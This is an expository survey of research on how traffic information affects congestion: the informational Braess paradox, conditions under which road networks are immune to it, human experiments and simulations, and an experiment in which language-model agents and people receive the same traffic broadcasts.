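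Drivers may also know about the link but not how long it will take that day. In a variant that Weller retells, roadworks add 30 minutes to the link on half the days. Drivers who don't know which days have roadworks avoid the link and take 83 minutes, while drivers who do know take 87.5 minutes on average. Bertschinger and colleagues constructed a similar variant and noted that Braess's paradox often arises in computer networks too. They suggest that engineers could avoid the paradox by changing the signals that routers receive about the network, without redesigning the routing algorithms.

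### A general theory of partial road knowledge

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) extends the example to any network and any pattern of knowledge. It divides drivers into groups that each know certain roads and can use only routes made up of those roads. In equilibrium, all the routes a group uses take the same time, and no other route the group knows is faster. Groups can have different travel times, as the informed and uninformed drivers do above. With divisible traffic, such an equilibrium always exists, and if there are several, each road takes the same time in all of them.

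The informational Braess paradox occurs when a group that learns about additional roads ends up with a longer travel time, while the other groups' knowledge stays the same. It occurs when all six drivers learn of the link, because they form a single group whose travel time rises from 83 to 92. If only one driver learns of it, that driver gains and only the others lose, so the paradox does not occur. The definition therefore leaves out many disclosures that lower social welfare.

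In *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, Alqithami (2026) counts everyone's delay instead. One example uses the travel times of the safe and risky roads on a good day, so the average again rises by a third, from 0.75 to 1, when all the drivers know the faster road instead of half. This is not an informational Braess paradox, because the drivers who have just learned of the road are no worse off than before. Alqithami proves that any network with at least two routes can have travel times for which informing more drivers raises the average delay.

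### Which networks are immune

Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem identifies the networks in which new information can never harm the group that learns it, whatever the travel times, the amount of traffic and what each group knew at first.

Suppose everyone going from the suburb to the city must cross one bridge. Two roads lead to the bridge and two lead on from it, which gives four routes. This network is immune, but it would stop being immune if the city added a bypass around the bridge.

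An immune network is a chain of one or more blocks, and every route passes through the points where the blocks join. Within a block, each route must have at least one road that no other route uses. Separate roads side by side form such a block, and so does a shared road that splits into several. The bridge network is a chain of two blocks, each with two roads side by side. With the bypass, not every route crosses the bridge, so the whole network becomes one block. It is then no longer immune, because each of the four routes over the bridge shares both of its roads with other routes.

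The six-car network also breaks the rule if we count the route that crosses the link from S to N. The theory treats roads as two-way, although no driver in the example would want to go that way.

The bypass network shows how a group's own new knowledge can hurt it. In this example from Acemoglu and colleagues, with place names and units added here, 3,250 locals and 1,000 visitors use these roads, and x is the number of cars on a road in thousands:

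| Road | Travel time | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| A, to the bridge | x/2 | Visitors |
| B, to the bridge | x + 0.75 | Locals |
| C, from the bridge | 4x/3 | Locals |
| D, from the bridge | 2 | Visitors |
| Bypass | x | Both |

At first, 750 locals take B and C, the other 2,500 take the bypass, and all the visitors take A and D. Every trip takes 2.5 units of time. Then the locals learn about A, which is faster than B. In the new equilibrium, 1,500 locals cross the bridge by A and C. They slow A down so much that the visitors move to the bypass, which now carries 2,750 cars instead of 2,500. Every trip now takes 2.75 units. Locals would not save time by ignoring what they learned, because B and C together also take 2.75.

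This network is series-parallel, and earlier work by the game theorist Milchtaich showed that such networks cannot suffer the ordinary Braess paradox, in which everyone knows all the roads. When some drivers don't know all the roads, only a smaller class of series-parallel networks is always safe when they learn about more. Every series-parallel network is safe if only one group is missing roads and it learns about all of them at once, but the locals were harmed when both groups were missing roads.

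### Why the theorem holds

In a chain of blocks, every driver passes through the same joints, so a driver's total time is the sum of the times in each block. If learning about a road makes a group slower overall, it must make the group slower in at least one block. To rule out an overall slowdown, it is therefore enough to show that this cannot happen in any block.

The argument is easiest for a block of separate roads side by side. Suppose the group that learned about a road ends up slower. Then some roads have slowed down. Any group that lost time had been using only those roads, because otherwise it could have stayed on a road that had not slowed down. Any group that did not lose time is not using them now, because it knew the same roads before and would have been better off on them then. The roads that slowed down therefore carry no more traffic in total than before, so at least one of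 them carries no more than it did. But a road with no more traffic cannot have slowed down, so the group that learned about a road cannot end up slower.

For other blocks, Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument step by step to more roads. The extension relies on each route having a road that no other route uses. The argument fails in the bypass network because it lacks this property. Drivers there stopped using the locals' old route over B and C, yet that route became slower because cars arriving from A filled C.

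To prove the converse, they show that every network outside the immune class contains one of nine small patterns, including the six-car network and the bypass network. They give each pattern travel times that produce the paradox and assume that no driver knows about the other roads that could interfere.

### How often this could happen

The theorem shows that a vulnerable network has some travel times and some pattern of knowledge that produce the paradox. Acemoglu and colleagues note that few real road networks are immune, and conclude that the paradox is difficult to rule out in practice. They leave open how common these harmful conditions are and whether anyone can detect the effect on real roads. Their full characterisation also assumes that all drivers share one starting point and one destination.

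Their results do show a limit to the harm when travel times rise linearly with traffic. The total time in equilibrium is then at most a third above the lowest total a planner could achieve using only the roads each group knows. Learning about more roads cannot raise that lowest total, so it cannot raise the equilibrium total by more than a third. In the six-car example, the increase is 11%. *On Information Controls* (2026) also treats Braess's link as newly disclosed, and in its version the increase reaches the limit, with the time for every trip rising from 1.5 to 2. There is no such limit if travel times can curve upwards arbitrarily steeply.

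Research on the ordinary paradox gives some idea of how often revealing a road makes traffic worse, because building a road has the same effect as revealing one that nobody knew. The frequency depends heavily on the type of network. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in large random networks. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (Lu and Miller, 2026) found it much rarer in street grids where all the original roads are alike and lead towards the destination. In square grids smaller than 7 × 7 blocks, no single added road can cause it. In grids with sides of up to 100 blocks, at most about 4% of the possible added roads can cause it under some linear travel times, and fewer would under the travel times of a particular street.

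*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calls Braess' paradox neither rare nor anomalous and cites reports of it from New York, Boston and Seoul. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, found that it can still occur when simulated drivers have the kind of information a navigation app provides. This evidence doesn't show how often harm occurs when groups of drivers know different roads.

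### Learning about an accident on the way

Drivers often get news after they have set out, for example from a sign warning of an accident ahead. Unnikrishnan and Waller showed in 2009 that such information usually shortens trips in their model but lengthens them on some networks. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, tested this possibility with paid participants.

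Their network resembles the six-car one. Twelve players travel from A to D through B or C, and a one-way link runs from C to B. The roads from A to C and from B to D each cost x, where x is the number of players on that road, while the roads from A to B and from C to D always cost 10. The link costs 20 when there is an accident on it, which happens 20% of the time, and 1 otherwise. In one version of the game, players choose their whole route in advance. In the other, those who reach C find out whether the link is clear before they choose how to continue.

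Without the information, the link costs 4.8 on average. In theory, half the players should take each ordinary route at a cost of 16, because a trip over the link would cost 16.8. The information makes C more attractive, since players there can avoid the link when it is not clear. In the predicted equilibrium, eight players go to C. When the link is clear, five of them take it and crowd the road from B to D. The average trip then costs 18, and the total for all twelve rises from 192 to 216.

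The participants were 144 students and staff at an Australian university, in 12 groups of 12. Each group played 20 rounds with the information and 20 without, and half the groups played the rounds with the information first. After every round, players saw the traffic on all the routes. They were paid according to their travel costs in one randomly chosen round with the information and one without.

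| Total travel cost per group | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 192 | 216 |
| Average of all rounds | 210.6 | 219.2 |
| Average of the last three rounds | 194.8 | 219.3 |

The total was higher with the information in 11 of the 12 groups, but the gap over all rounds was only about a third of the predicted size. Without the information, an average of 1.8 players gambled on the link, although the predicted number was zero. This raised the total without the information and made the information look less harmful. In the last three rounds, that total was close to the prediction, so the harm appears to grow as players gain experience, though this is based on only three rounds per group.

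In rounds with an accident, the information generally lowered the total cost. This benefit also depended on uninformed players gambling, because the information kept players off a link that cost 20. If uninformed players had avoided the link as theory predicts, the information would have raised the total even in those rounds, from 192 to 200. The information also made costs steadier, reducing the standard deviation of the total from 24.9 to 15.5. A welfare score that included predictability might therefore be higher with the information, even though the average trip took longer.

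The same theory would also predict harm if accidents happened half the time instead of 20% of the time, with a rise from 16 to 17 per trip. But the harm depends on the network. Wijayaratna and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by Lu, Gao and others, in which players also learned about an incident while travelling through a network with three routes. The information reduced total travel time in those experiments, and about 90% of participants in the later one chose routes on which they would receive it.

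## Simulated drivers who receive traffic reports

The participants in the accident experiment needed many rounds to come close to the predicted equilibrium. Equilibrium theory leaves out this adjustment period and describes only where traffic would settle. Drivers on real roads react to reports that are minutes old, some ignore the reports, and thousands may react at once. An agent-based simulation can include all of this, and its traffic may never reach equilibrium.

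Some researchers measure the welfare of simulated drivers by average travel time, and others by flow, the number of cars that pass a point per second. Transparency can vary with what the traffic reports measure, how old they are, and how many drivers follow them.

### Two roads and a message board

In *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario* (2000), Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues simulated drivers who use current traffic information to choose between two roads. They studied the two-road case again in *The impact of real-time information in a two-route scenario* (2002), and other researchers adopted the design with variations. *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2009) describes one of these versions in full.

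In their version, each road is a row of 2,000 cells. A cell is 7.5 metres long and holds at most one car, so the road is 15 kilometres long. Every second, each car goes through four steps, which come from a standard traffic model by Nagel and Schreckenberg:

- The car speeds up by one cell per second, unless it is already at the maximum of three (81 km/h).
- If it has fewer empty cells in front of it than its speed, it slows down to that number.
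- With a probability of 25%, it slows down by one more cell per second for no reason.
- It moves forward by as many cells as its speed.

The random braking can cause jams without any accident. When one driver brakes, the next may have to brake too, and in dense traffic the slowdown spreads backwards along the road.

One new car arrives every second. Some drivers, called dynamic, take whichever road is better according to a board at the entrance. The others, called static, ignore the board and pick a road at random. In most runs, half the drivers are dynamic. The program deletes any car that cannot enter the road its driver has chosen. Traffic does not affect the arrival rate, so no one stays at home or leaves earlier to avoid a jam.

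In the simplest version, the board shows the travel time each car reports when it reaches the end of a road, and the next dynamic driver takes the road with the shorter time. Wahle and colleagues found that information meant to spread cars more efficiently could destabilise traffic and reduce the system's overall performance. Wahle's thesis, *Information in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, attributes the loss to concentration, in which drivers who see the same report crowd onto the same road.

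The board can do little to help in this model. The two roads are equally long and have no accidents or roadworks, so drivers who choose at random already split almost evenly. The model is therefore more useful for showing how reports can do harm than for measuring whether they do more harm than good.

### Why late reports make traffic swing

The travel times on the board are already out of date when they appear, because cars post them at the end of the road. On an almost empty road in this model, a car averages 2.75 cells per second and takes 12 minutes, so the posted time reflects conditions for a driver who set out 12 minutes earlier. In a jam, the information is even older because cars take longer to reach the end.

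A smaller example shows the effect of this delay. Suppose 20 cars a minute choose between two identical roads, A and B. Each road takes 10 minutes to drive and ends at a traffic light that lets through at most 12 cars a minute. If the drivers split evenly, each light gets 10 cars a minute and nobody waits. If half the drivers instead follow a board that shows the travel time of the last car to leave each road, and the other half choose at random, the road with the shorter reported time gets 15 cars a minute and the other gets 5.

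Suppose the board favours A at first. After 10 minutes the extra cars reach A's light, a queue starts to form, and the board switches to B. But 150 cars are already on their way to A's light, so the queue grows for another 10 minutes, to 30 cars. By then the extra cars on B have reached B's light, and a queue starts there too.

If the board has favoured one road for D minutes, it goes on to favour the other for

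```
10 + 0.375 · D  minutes
```

Each period consists of the 10 minutes that cars need to reach the light, plus any further time until the reported delay on the road with the shrinking queue falls below the delay on the road with the growing one. The periods lengthen from 10 minutes to 13.75 and then 15.2, and settle at 16. From then on, a queue of up to 48 cars forms at one light and then at the other, and the average driver waits 1.7 minutes, all because of the board.

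The wait depends on how many drivers follow it:

| Share of drivers who follow the board | Longest queue, in cars | Average wait, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 12 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 48 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 118 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 182 | 7.5 |

If everyone follows the board, the swings grow without limit. When everyone avoids a road, no cars report new travel times from it, so the board keeps showing the last slow travel time long after the queue has cleared.

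The same thing happens on less symmetrical roads. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), simulated drivers chose between a bypass and a two-lane main road with a stalled vehicle on it. When they chose based on current travel times, the travel time on the main road swung strongly. The duration of each swing was related to how long the jam took to clear after drivers started to divert.

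The delay can also come from drivers who plan their trips in advance. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* (1997) describes a program that simulated the city's traffic, moved some trips to routes that had been faster in that run, and simulated the traffic again. If one of two similar routes was slower, the program moved trips from it to the other, which could then be the slower one in the next run. When the swings became too visible, the researchers discarded the latest plans and moved a smaller share of the trips. Moving fewer trips works for the same reason as a low share of followers in the table.

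### What the board should show

In the example with the traffic lights, the swings disappear if the board shows how many cars are on each road. Each car is then counted as soon as it enters a road, 10 minutes before it could join a queue. Arriving drivers switch to the other road as soon as one has a few more cars, so each light gets about 10 cars a minute. Here, more transparency, in the form of fresher information, removes the harm caused by showing travel times.

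The study of the main road and the bypass reached a similar conclusion. Travel time on the main road lagged behind the number of vehicles on it, so the number of vehicles when a driver set out predicted that driver's travel time better than the current travel time did. Results were better when drivers responded to these predictions than when they responded to current travel times. Even so, travel time on the main road rose abruptly once about 1,000 vehicles an hour arrived in each lane, because a better report can divide the traffic well but doesn't add capacity.

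Dong and colleagues compared four kinds of report on their two roads. Besides travel times, they tried the current average speed on each road, which earlier work had found to be better because it avoids the lag. In this model, however, average speed fluctuates with the random braking. A third report measures how tightly the cars are bunched by squaring the number of cars in each cluster without gaps and adding up the squares. Ten cars stuck bumper to bumper score 100, while ten cars with gaps between them score 10.

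The remaining report is a forecast. A control centre takes the current position of every car, simulates the traffic some time ahead, and shows drivers how bunched the cars will be then. The forecast is a better calculation from the same data as the report on current bunching. Flow was highest when the centre simulated about 60 seconds ahead. Flow on the two roads swung visibly with the other three reports, and was steadier and higher with the forecast.

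Any such forecast has to account for how drivers will react to it. If a centre announces that A will be clear in ten minutes, so many drivers may choose A that the announcement turns out wrong. Dong and colleagues' centre computes its forecast as if arriving drivers chose routes based on the current bunching, although they actually choose based on the forecast. At most 60 cars arrive during the 60-second forecast horizon, which limits the error.

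Dong and colleagues conclude that the forecast is the best of the four reports, but this depends on measuring welfare by flow. With the forecast, the number of cars on each road rose from 290 to 780, and their average speed was the lowest of the four. The two roads share one exit in this version, and only one car per second can leave through it, so with 1,560 cars on the roads, the average trip must take at least 26 minutes, more than twice as long as on an empty road. But higher flow also means that the program turns fewer cars away at the entrance. It deletes those cars, so they add nothing to the measured travel time. A fair comparison would have to count the delay of the drivers who could not get in, which the model leaves out.

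### How many drivers should follow the reports

When navigation systems were rare, researchers asked what would happen as more cars had them, and many of the answers were encouraging. In *A Monopolistic Market for Advanced Traveller Information Systems and Road Use Efficiency*, Zhang and Verhoef cite simulations in which equipped drivers saved 7% to 20% of their travel time. Network-wide time savings ranged from 1% to 55%, with different shares of equipped drivers.

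The two-road simulations are less favourable. *Increase of Traffic Flux in Two-Route Systems by Disobeying the Provided Information* (Sun, Jiang and Wang, 2010) finds that flow in the earlier version of the model falls as more drivers follow reports of travel times or average speeds. In the paper's modified version, flow stays almost the same whatever share of drivers follows these reports or reports on bunching. Flow rises slightly as more drivers follow Dong and colleagues' forecast. A high share of followers thus reduces flow only with certain reports and under certain assumptions about the roads.

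The benefit can peak at an intermediate share of informed drivers when traffic would otherwise split unevenly. In the example with the traffic lights, suppose that 65% of the drivers who ignore the board take A out of habit. If nobody follows the board, 13 cars a minute reach a light that can handle 12, and A's queue grows for as long as the rush lasts. If between about 8% and 38% of drivers follow the board, enough of them move to B to clear the queue on A without starting one on B. This assumes that they stay with B when the board shows equal times. Above 38%, B's light can't handle the traffic when all the followers choose B together, and the swings begin.

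Simulations of larger systems give similar results. *Information impact on transportation systems* (Litescu, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2015) simulated drivers who use real-time information to avoid congestion, and found that informing all of them can be no better than informing none, and may be worse. *Traffic efficiency optimization through V2X* (Backfrieder, 2018) simulated cars that exchange messages with a central router, which guides them around jams. Average travel time, fuel consumption and emissions improved even when many cars could not communicate. Late or lost messages could make the rerouting considerably less effective, even if every car could communicate.

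For a road authority, this means that the best share of informed drivers rises as the reports get fresher and also depends on how unevenly drivers would split between routes without them.

### Drivers with a navigation app

A modern app shows more than the last car's travel time, because it tracks the positions of many phones. Bittihn and Schadschneider built this into their simulation of a Braess network, which has the same layout as the six-car example. Each road is a row of cells, and a car moves forward only if the next cell is free. If a share ρ of the cells on a road is occupied, the app estimates the time for a road of L cells as

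```
T = L / (1 − ρ)
```

For example, a road of 100 cells takes 125 steps to cross when a fifth of its cells are occupied. The formula is exact for a circular road once traffic has settled, and approximate elsewhere.

The simulated drivers follow the app in 90% of cases and otherwise choose at random. They also keep their previous route if the expected times are nearly equal, and may choose a different road if the entrance to one is blocked. Every car that finishes a trip starts another, so the number of cars stays fixed.

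When the drivers saw the travel time of the last car to finish, their choices swung strongly around the equilibrium, as on Wahle and colleagues' two roads. When they saw the app's estimates and there was no link, traffic settled into the equilibrium, with half the cars on each route. Adding the link gave different results in different tests. In one, with a short link and few cars, nearly all the cars took the link and saved time.

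In another test, the link would also have shortened everyone's trip if the cars had kept to their equilibrium routes. With the app, drivers matched the equilibrium split on average, but the numbers on the three routes kept swinging around it, and trips took longer than without the link. This loss differs from Braess's paradox, in which the added link makes the equilibrium itself worse. A planner who had calculated only the equilibria would have opened the link and expected shorter trips.

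*Exploring the Braess Paradox* reports a similar gap between calculation and simulation. When its simulated drivers chose routes in real time to save travel time, the results differed from those of a fixed assignment of drivers to routes, especially in heavy congestion.

Bittihn and Schadschneider also simulated drivers who had no app and relied on their own last 30 trips. This information is much older than the last car's travel time, but it too brought the traffic to its equilibrium. A likely reason is that drivers remember different trips and an average over 30 trips changes slowly, so they switch routes a few at a time. A posted travel time is public, so everyone who follows it switches at the same moment. If this explanation is right, old information is harmful mainly when many drivers receive the same piece of it.

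### Who gains while drivers learn

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* examines what happens when some travellers learn faster than others, an effect that averages don't show. Its simulated commuters receive no traffic reports. Each commuter estimates how long every route takes, usually chooses the one with the lowest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. After each trip, the commuter moves the estimate for that route towards the time the trip took. As a simplified example, after a 40-minute trip, a slow learner who had expected 30 minutes might now expect 31, while a fast learner might expect 35. The different learning rates represent unequal access to information and other resources.

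One of the networks is a simplified Amsterdam metro, with 100 commuters starting in the west and 100 in the east. In equilibrium, new lines help everybody on average and make the city more equal:

| Metro network | Total travel cost | Gap between west and east, per commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With a further planned connection | 6,648 | 4.5 |

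While the commuters are still learning, a new line can make travel more efficient but also increase inequality, because fast learners benefit before the others adapt. The equilibrium figures do not cover this period. The same reasoning suggests that when an app reveals a road, the first people to use it would gain the most. The simulation does not test this directly, because its commuters learn only from their own trips.

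Inequality can also favor uninformed drivers, who gain from what others know. Zhang and Verhoef show this with an equilibrium model in which people can stay at home and the only road has low capacity on a quarter of the days. With their parameter values, 1,067 people drive every day if nobody knows the road's condition. If everyone knows, 1,120 drive on good days and only 933 on bad days. Those 933 drive whatever they hear, so the information is of no direct use to them. Yet their average travel cost falls from 42.7 to 41.9, because the road is less crowded on bad days and only slightly more crowded on good ones.

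The people who react to the information can lose as it spreads. They drive only on good days, and some of the newly informed used to stay at home and now join them on those days. Zhang and Verhoef find that each increase in the share of informed drivers therefore harms those who already had the information. The result depends on flexible demand. In Dong and colleagues' model, a car arrives every second regardless of the traffic, so reports can only move drivers from one road to the other and cannot help uninformed drivers by keeping others at home.

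A routing app could account for such differences when it chooses each driver's route. *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) combines game theory with fair division methods to recommend routes, and tests this approach against simpler ones on New York City's road network.

### Simulated roads and measured traffic

The two roads in Dong and colleagues' study and the network in Bittihn and Schadschneider's are deliberately artificial, and neither team compared its simulated swings with traffic counts from a real road. The strength of the swings depends on the researchers' assumptions, such as how many drivers follow the reports and how soon they react.

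Other agent-based models have closer links to real traffic. Wahle's thesis describes a simulator that used live data from motorways in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia to estimate traffic across the whole network. It also reports that combining current conditions with patterns from past data gave good short-term and long-term forecasts. *An Agent-Based Simulation Model of Swiss Travel* (2003) gave every traveller a separate plan, even those going to the same place, and compared the simulated traffic with field data.

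A model can pass such checks and still be wrong about the effect of a report. Its forecasts may be accurate because traffic is similar from week to week, whatever drivers hear on the radio. To test whether reports cause the swings, researchers would need to compare traffic on the same roads, with the same demand, while varying the age of the reports or the share of drivers who receive them.

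## The same traffic reports given to people and to language-model agents

A laboratory can run that comparison on a small scale by keeping the roads and the number of drivers fixed and changing only the information. In the two main experiments described here, drivers repeatedly choose between two parallel roads, and the equilibrium split is also the best one for the group. A report can therefore do harm only by keeping drivers away from the equilibrium. News of Braess's link, by contrast, harms drivers by leading them to a worse equilibrium.

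### People who learn how crowded the roads were

Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, put people in groups of six who chose between two routes 40 times in a row. A driver on route A paid as many points as there were drivers on it, and a driver on route B paid twice the number of drivers on B. In equilibrium, four drivers take A and two take B. Everyone then pays 4 points, and a driver who changed routes would pay 5 or 6. With x drivers on A, the average cost is

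```
4 + (x − 4)² / 2
```

so one driver too many on either route raises it to 4.5, and two raise it to 6.

Each trip also earned the driver a random amount between 6 and 16 points. Uninformed drivers saw only what remained after the cost, so they could not tell whether a poor result came from traffic or from bad luck. Informed drivers also saw how many people had taken each route, in that period and in all earlier ones. The 48 groups, in China and the United States, each played 40 periods with nobody informed, 40 with three drivers informed and 40 with all six informed, in varying order. The *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give these average costs for the first two conditions that each group played:

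| Drivers informed | Periods 1–10 | Periods 31–40 | All 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| All six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone gave the highest cost at first and the lowest at the end, and both differences from informing nobody are statistically significant. The averages imply a cost of about 4.49 with everyone informed and 4.58 with nobody informed in periods 11 to 30, so on average the information was already helping by then. Over all 40 periods, the early loss nearly cancels the later gain. Whether such information is worth providing therefore depends on how long the same people keep sharing the same roads.

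In all three conditions, about four drivers took route A on average. The cost depended on how much that number varied from one period to the next. When everyone was informed, its standard deviation fell from 1.15 in the first ten periods to 0.82 in the last ten. Without information, it hardly changed. At first, too many informed drivers switched away from the route that had just been slow and made the other one slow. Later, they more often kept a good split. In the full data, fully informed groups had the four–two split twice in a row 12% of the time in the early periods and 35% in the late ones, compared with 15% and 18% for uninformed groups.

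Noussair and Qiao found that a simple memory model reproduces several of these patterns. Each driver in the model recalls a small random sample of past trips and takes the route that did better in that sample. Samples of two or three trips fit the data best. Differing memories may have kept people's swings small, as they probably did for Bittihn and Schadschneider's simulated drivers without an app.

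The best number of informed drivers is uncertain. In the last ten periods, the 36 Chinese groups had their lowest cost with everyone informed (4.30, against 4.43 with three informed). The 12 American groups had their lowest cost with three informed (4.38, against 4.48), but that difference could be due to chance. Experience also mattered when no one was informed. Groups that had already played both other conditions had an average cost of 4.38, against 4.59 for groups that started without information. They may have learned a workable split from the information or benefited from more practice.

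### Fifty agents and four broadcasts

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave the same traffic reports to people and to language-model agents. Their game has two identical roads. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an almost empty road takes about 20 minutes and a road with everyone on it takes 100. If a share p of the drivers takes one of the roads, the average travel time is

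```
p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p))  =  60 + 160(p − ½)²
```

An even split gives the lowest average, 60 minutes, and is an equilibrium.

The drivers in the main experiment were 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a language model made by OpenAI, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each simulated morning, every agent received a separate prompt with the rules, its own roads and travel times on the past five days, and the day's broadcast. It replied with a road and a one-sentence reason. The agents could not communicate, but the prompt asked them to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

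- No report.
- Numbers: yesterday's travel times on both roads.
- A tip: the name of the road that was less crowded.
- The tip plus a warning: many drivers would probably see the same information and switch, so that road might become congested.

| Broadcast | Average travel time, in minutes | Agents changing roads each day | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
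| No report | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Numbers | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The percentages in the last column account for most of the differences in travel time. The ideal is 50%, and 96% and 4% are equally far from it. Without a report, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, so the other road jammed instead. With the warning, nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road. Both patterns added about 35 minutes a day to the average driver's travel time. Fifty drivers choosing roads by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes, and the agents did no better than that with any of the broadcasts.

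The first three broadcasts can be ranked by transparency. Anyone who knows yesterday's travel times can work out which road was emptier, so the tip is a garbling of those times in Blackwell's sense. The average trip was shortest with the tip, the middle level of transparency. The warning doesn't belong on this scale because it adds a forecast of the drivers' behaviour rather than a fact about the roads.

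Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who follow a fixed learning rule. These drivers estimate each road's travel time from experience and reports, and usually choose the road with the lower estimate. Their trips averaged 61 minutes without a report. The numbers that helped the other population raised this average to 91 minutes by setting off swings like those of the rule-based drivers in the previous section.

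### How a warning keeps a road empty

Suppose 47 agents are on road A and three are on road B. The broadcast says that B is less crowded and warns that many drivers may switch to it. An agent that believes the warning expects a jam on B and stays on A. Nearly all the agents do this, so B remains almost empty and the forecast is wrong. The next morning, the agents hear the same broadcast and respond the same way.

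A trip on A takes 95.2 minutes in this example. If only one agent moved to B, its trip would take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69. The jam is therefore not an equilibrium, unlike the slow traffic in Braess's network. Almost every agent could save time by changing roads but does not try. The researchers extended all ten runs to day 100, and traffic was still jammed in every one.

The agents did not learn from experience. In runs with 20 agents, they changed roads after only 3% of slow days. An agent that took the empty road and had a fast trip typically went back to the crowded one the next morning. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but only 13% of agents then took the emptier road, although the broadcast showed it had been much faster. Adding the same numbers to the tip alone raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because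 82% of agents then took the emptier road and filled it.

To test whether the jam depended on habit, Ezaki and colleagues changed the broadcast on day 31 in new runs. When they replaced the warning with numbers, at least 96% of the agents took the previously empty road the next morning, which moved the jam there. The average travel time then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes in days 36 to 50. When they replaced the numbers with the warning, no agent took the recommended road on the first day. The agents were reacting to the current message, and its exact wording mattered. One rewording of the warning had the same effect as the original, another gave an average of 83 minutes, and a stronger version put nearly every agent on the same road.

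### Warning only some of the agents

The warning reduced average travel time only when five or ten of the 20 agents in a group received it and the rest received the numbers. The average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty.

This happens because the two messages produce opposite errors. Of the agents that receive numbers, 69.5% take the previously emptier road, which is too many. Of those that receive the warning, only 3.8% do. If a share x of the agents receives the warning and both kinds keep behaving as before, the share on the emptier road is

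```
0.695 − 0.657x
```

which equals one half when x is 0.30. Of the shares that the researchers tested, those closest to the best result were slightly lower, at 5 agents out of 20 (65 minutes) and 12 out of 50 (63.5 minutes). The calculation predicts about 60 minutes for both. It leaves out variation from day to day and any change in behaviour caused by mixing the two kinds of agent.

Informing only some of the drivers was also best on the safe and risky roads described earlier, but for a different reason. Those drivers responded correctly to what they knew, and partial disclosure kept too many of them from using the good road at once. Here, informing only some agents works because two groups make mistakes that cancel out. A traffic service that wanted to use this effect would first have to measure both mistakes, which differ between models.

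### Other models, and agents that reason first

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and settings. They also let some of the models reason before answering. The table shows averages over five runs of 50 agents each:

| Model | Minutes with tip | Minutes with tip and warning | On emptier road with tip | On emptier road with tip and warning |
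|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% |

The warning made agents avoid the emptier road more in every row except that of GPT-6 Luna with reasoning, where almost all of them avoided it already. The cost of the warning varied much more, from 3 minutes to 29 in those rows. Part of the reason is that the average time depends on two things:

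```
60 + 160 · [ (mean of f − ½)²  +  variance of f ]
```

where f is the share of agents that take the previously emptier road on a given day. With Claude and Gemini, the warning moved the mean further from one half, which added 12.5 and 10.7 minutes. It also made f steadier from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. A response can thus become more one-sided without making traffic much worse, if it was erratic before.

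Reasoning had opposite effects in the two OpenAI models. It greatly reduced the harm from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini, although medium reasoning did worse than low. In the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning raised the average time with the tip alone from 68 to 92 minutes. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, 88% of Luna's stated reasons with the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Luna probably inferred the content of the warning without being given it. These one-sentence reasons may not show how a model reached its choice, but they fit what the agents did.

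Looking one step ahead is harmful here if everyone does it. A driver who expects the others to go to B is better off staying on A. But if the others reason this way too, they will also stay on A, which makes B the better choice, and the reasoning can continue forever. The only rule that still makes sense when all drivers follow it independently is to choose each road half the time.

### People given the same broadcasts

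Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online and split them into 12 groups of 20 that each played 40 rounds. Six groups saw the numbers and six saw the tip plus the warning, in the same words the agents had received. Each person earned a small bonus that grew as their own average travel time fell.

The groups of people averaged 62.0 minutes with the numbers and 61.8 with the warning. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. People did much better than the agents but no better than chance, since 20 drivers who choose by coin toss also average 62.0 minutes. The fully informed groups in Noussair and Qiao's experiment, however, did better than chance by the end. They paid 4.34, whereas six drivers who each independently chose route A with a probability of two thirds would pay 4.67 on average.

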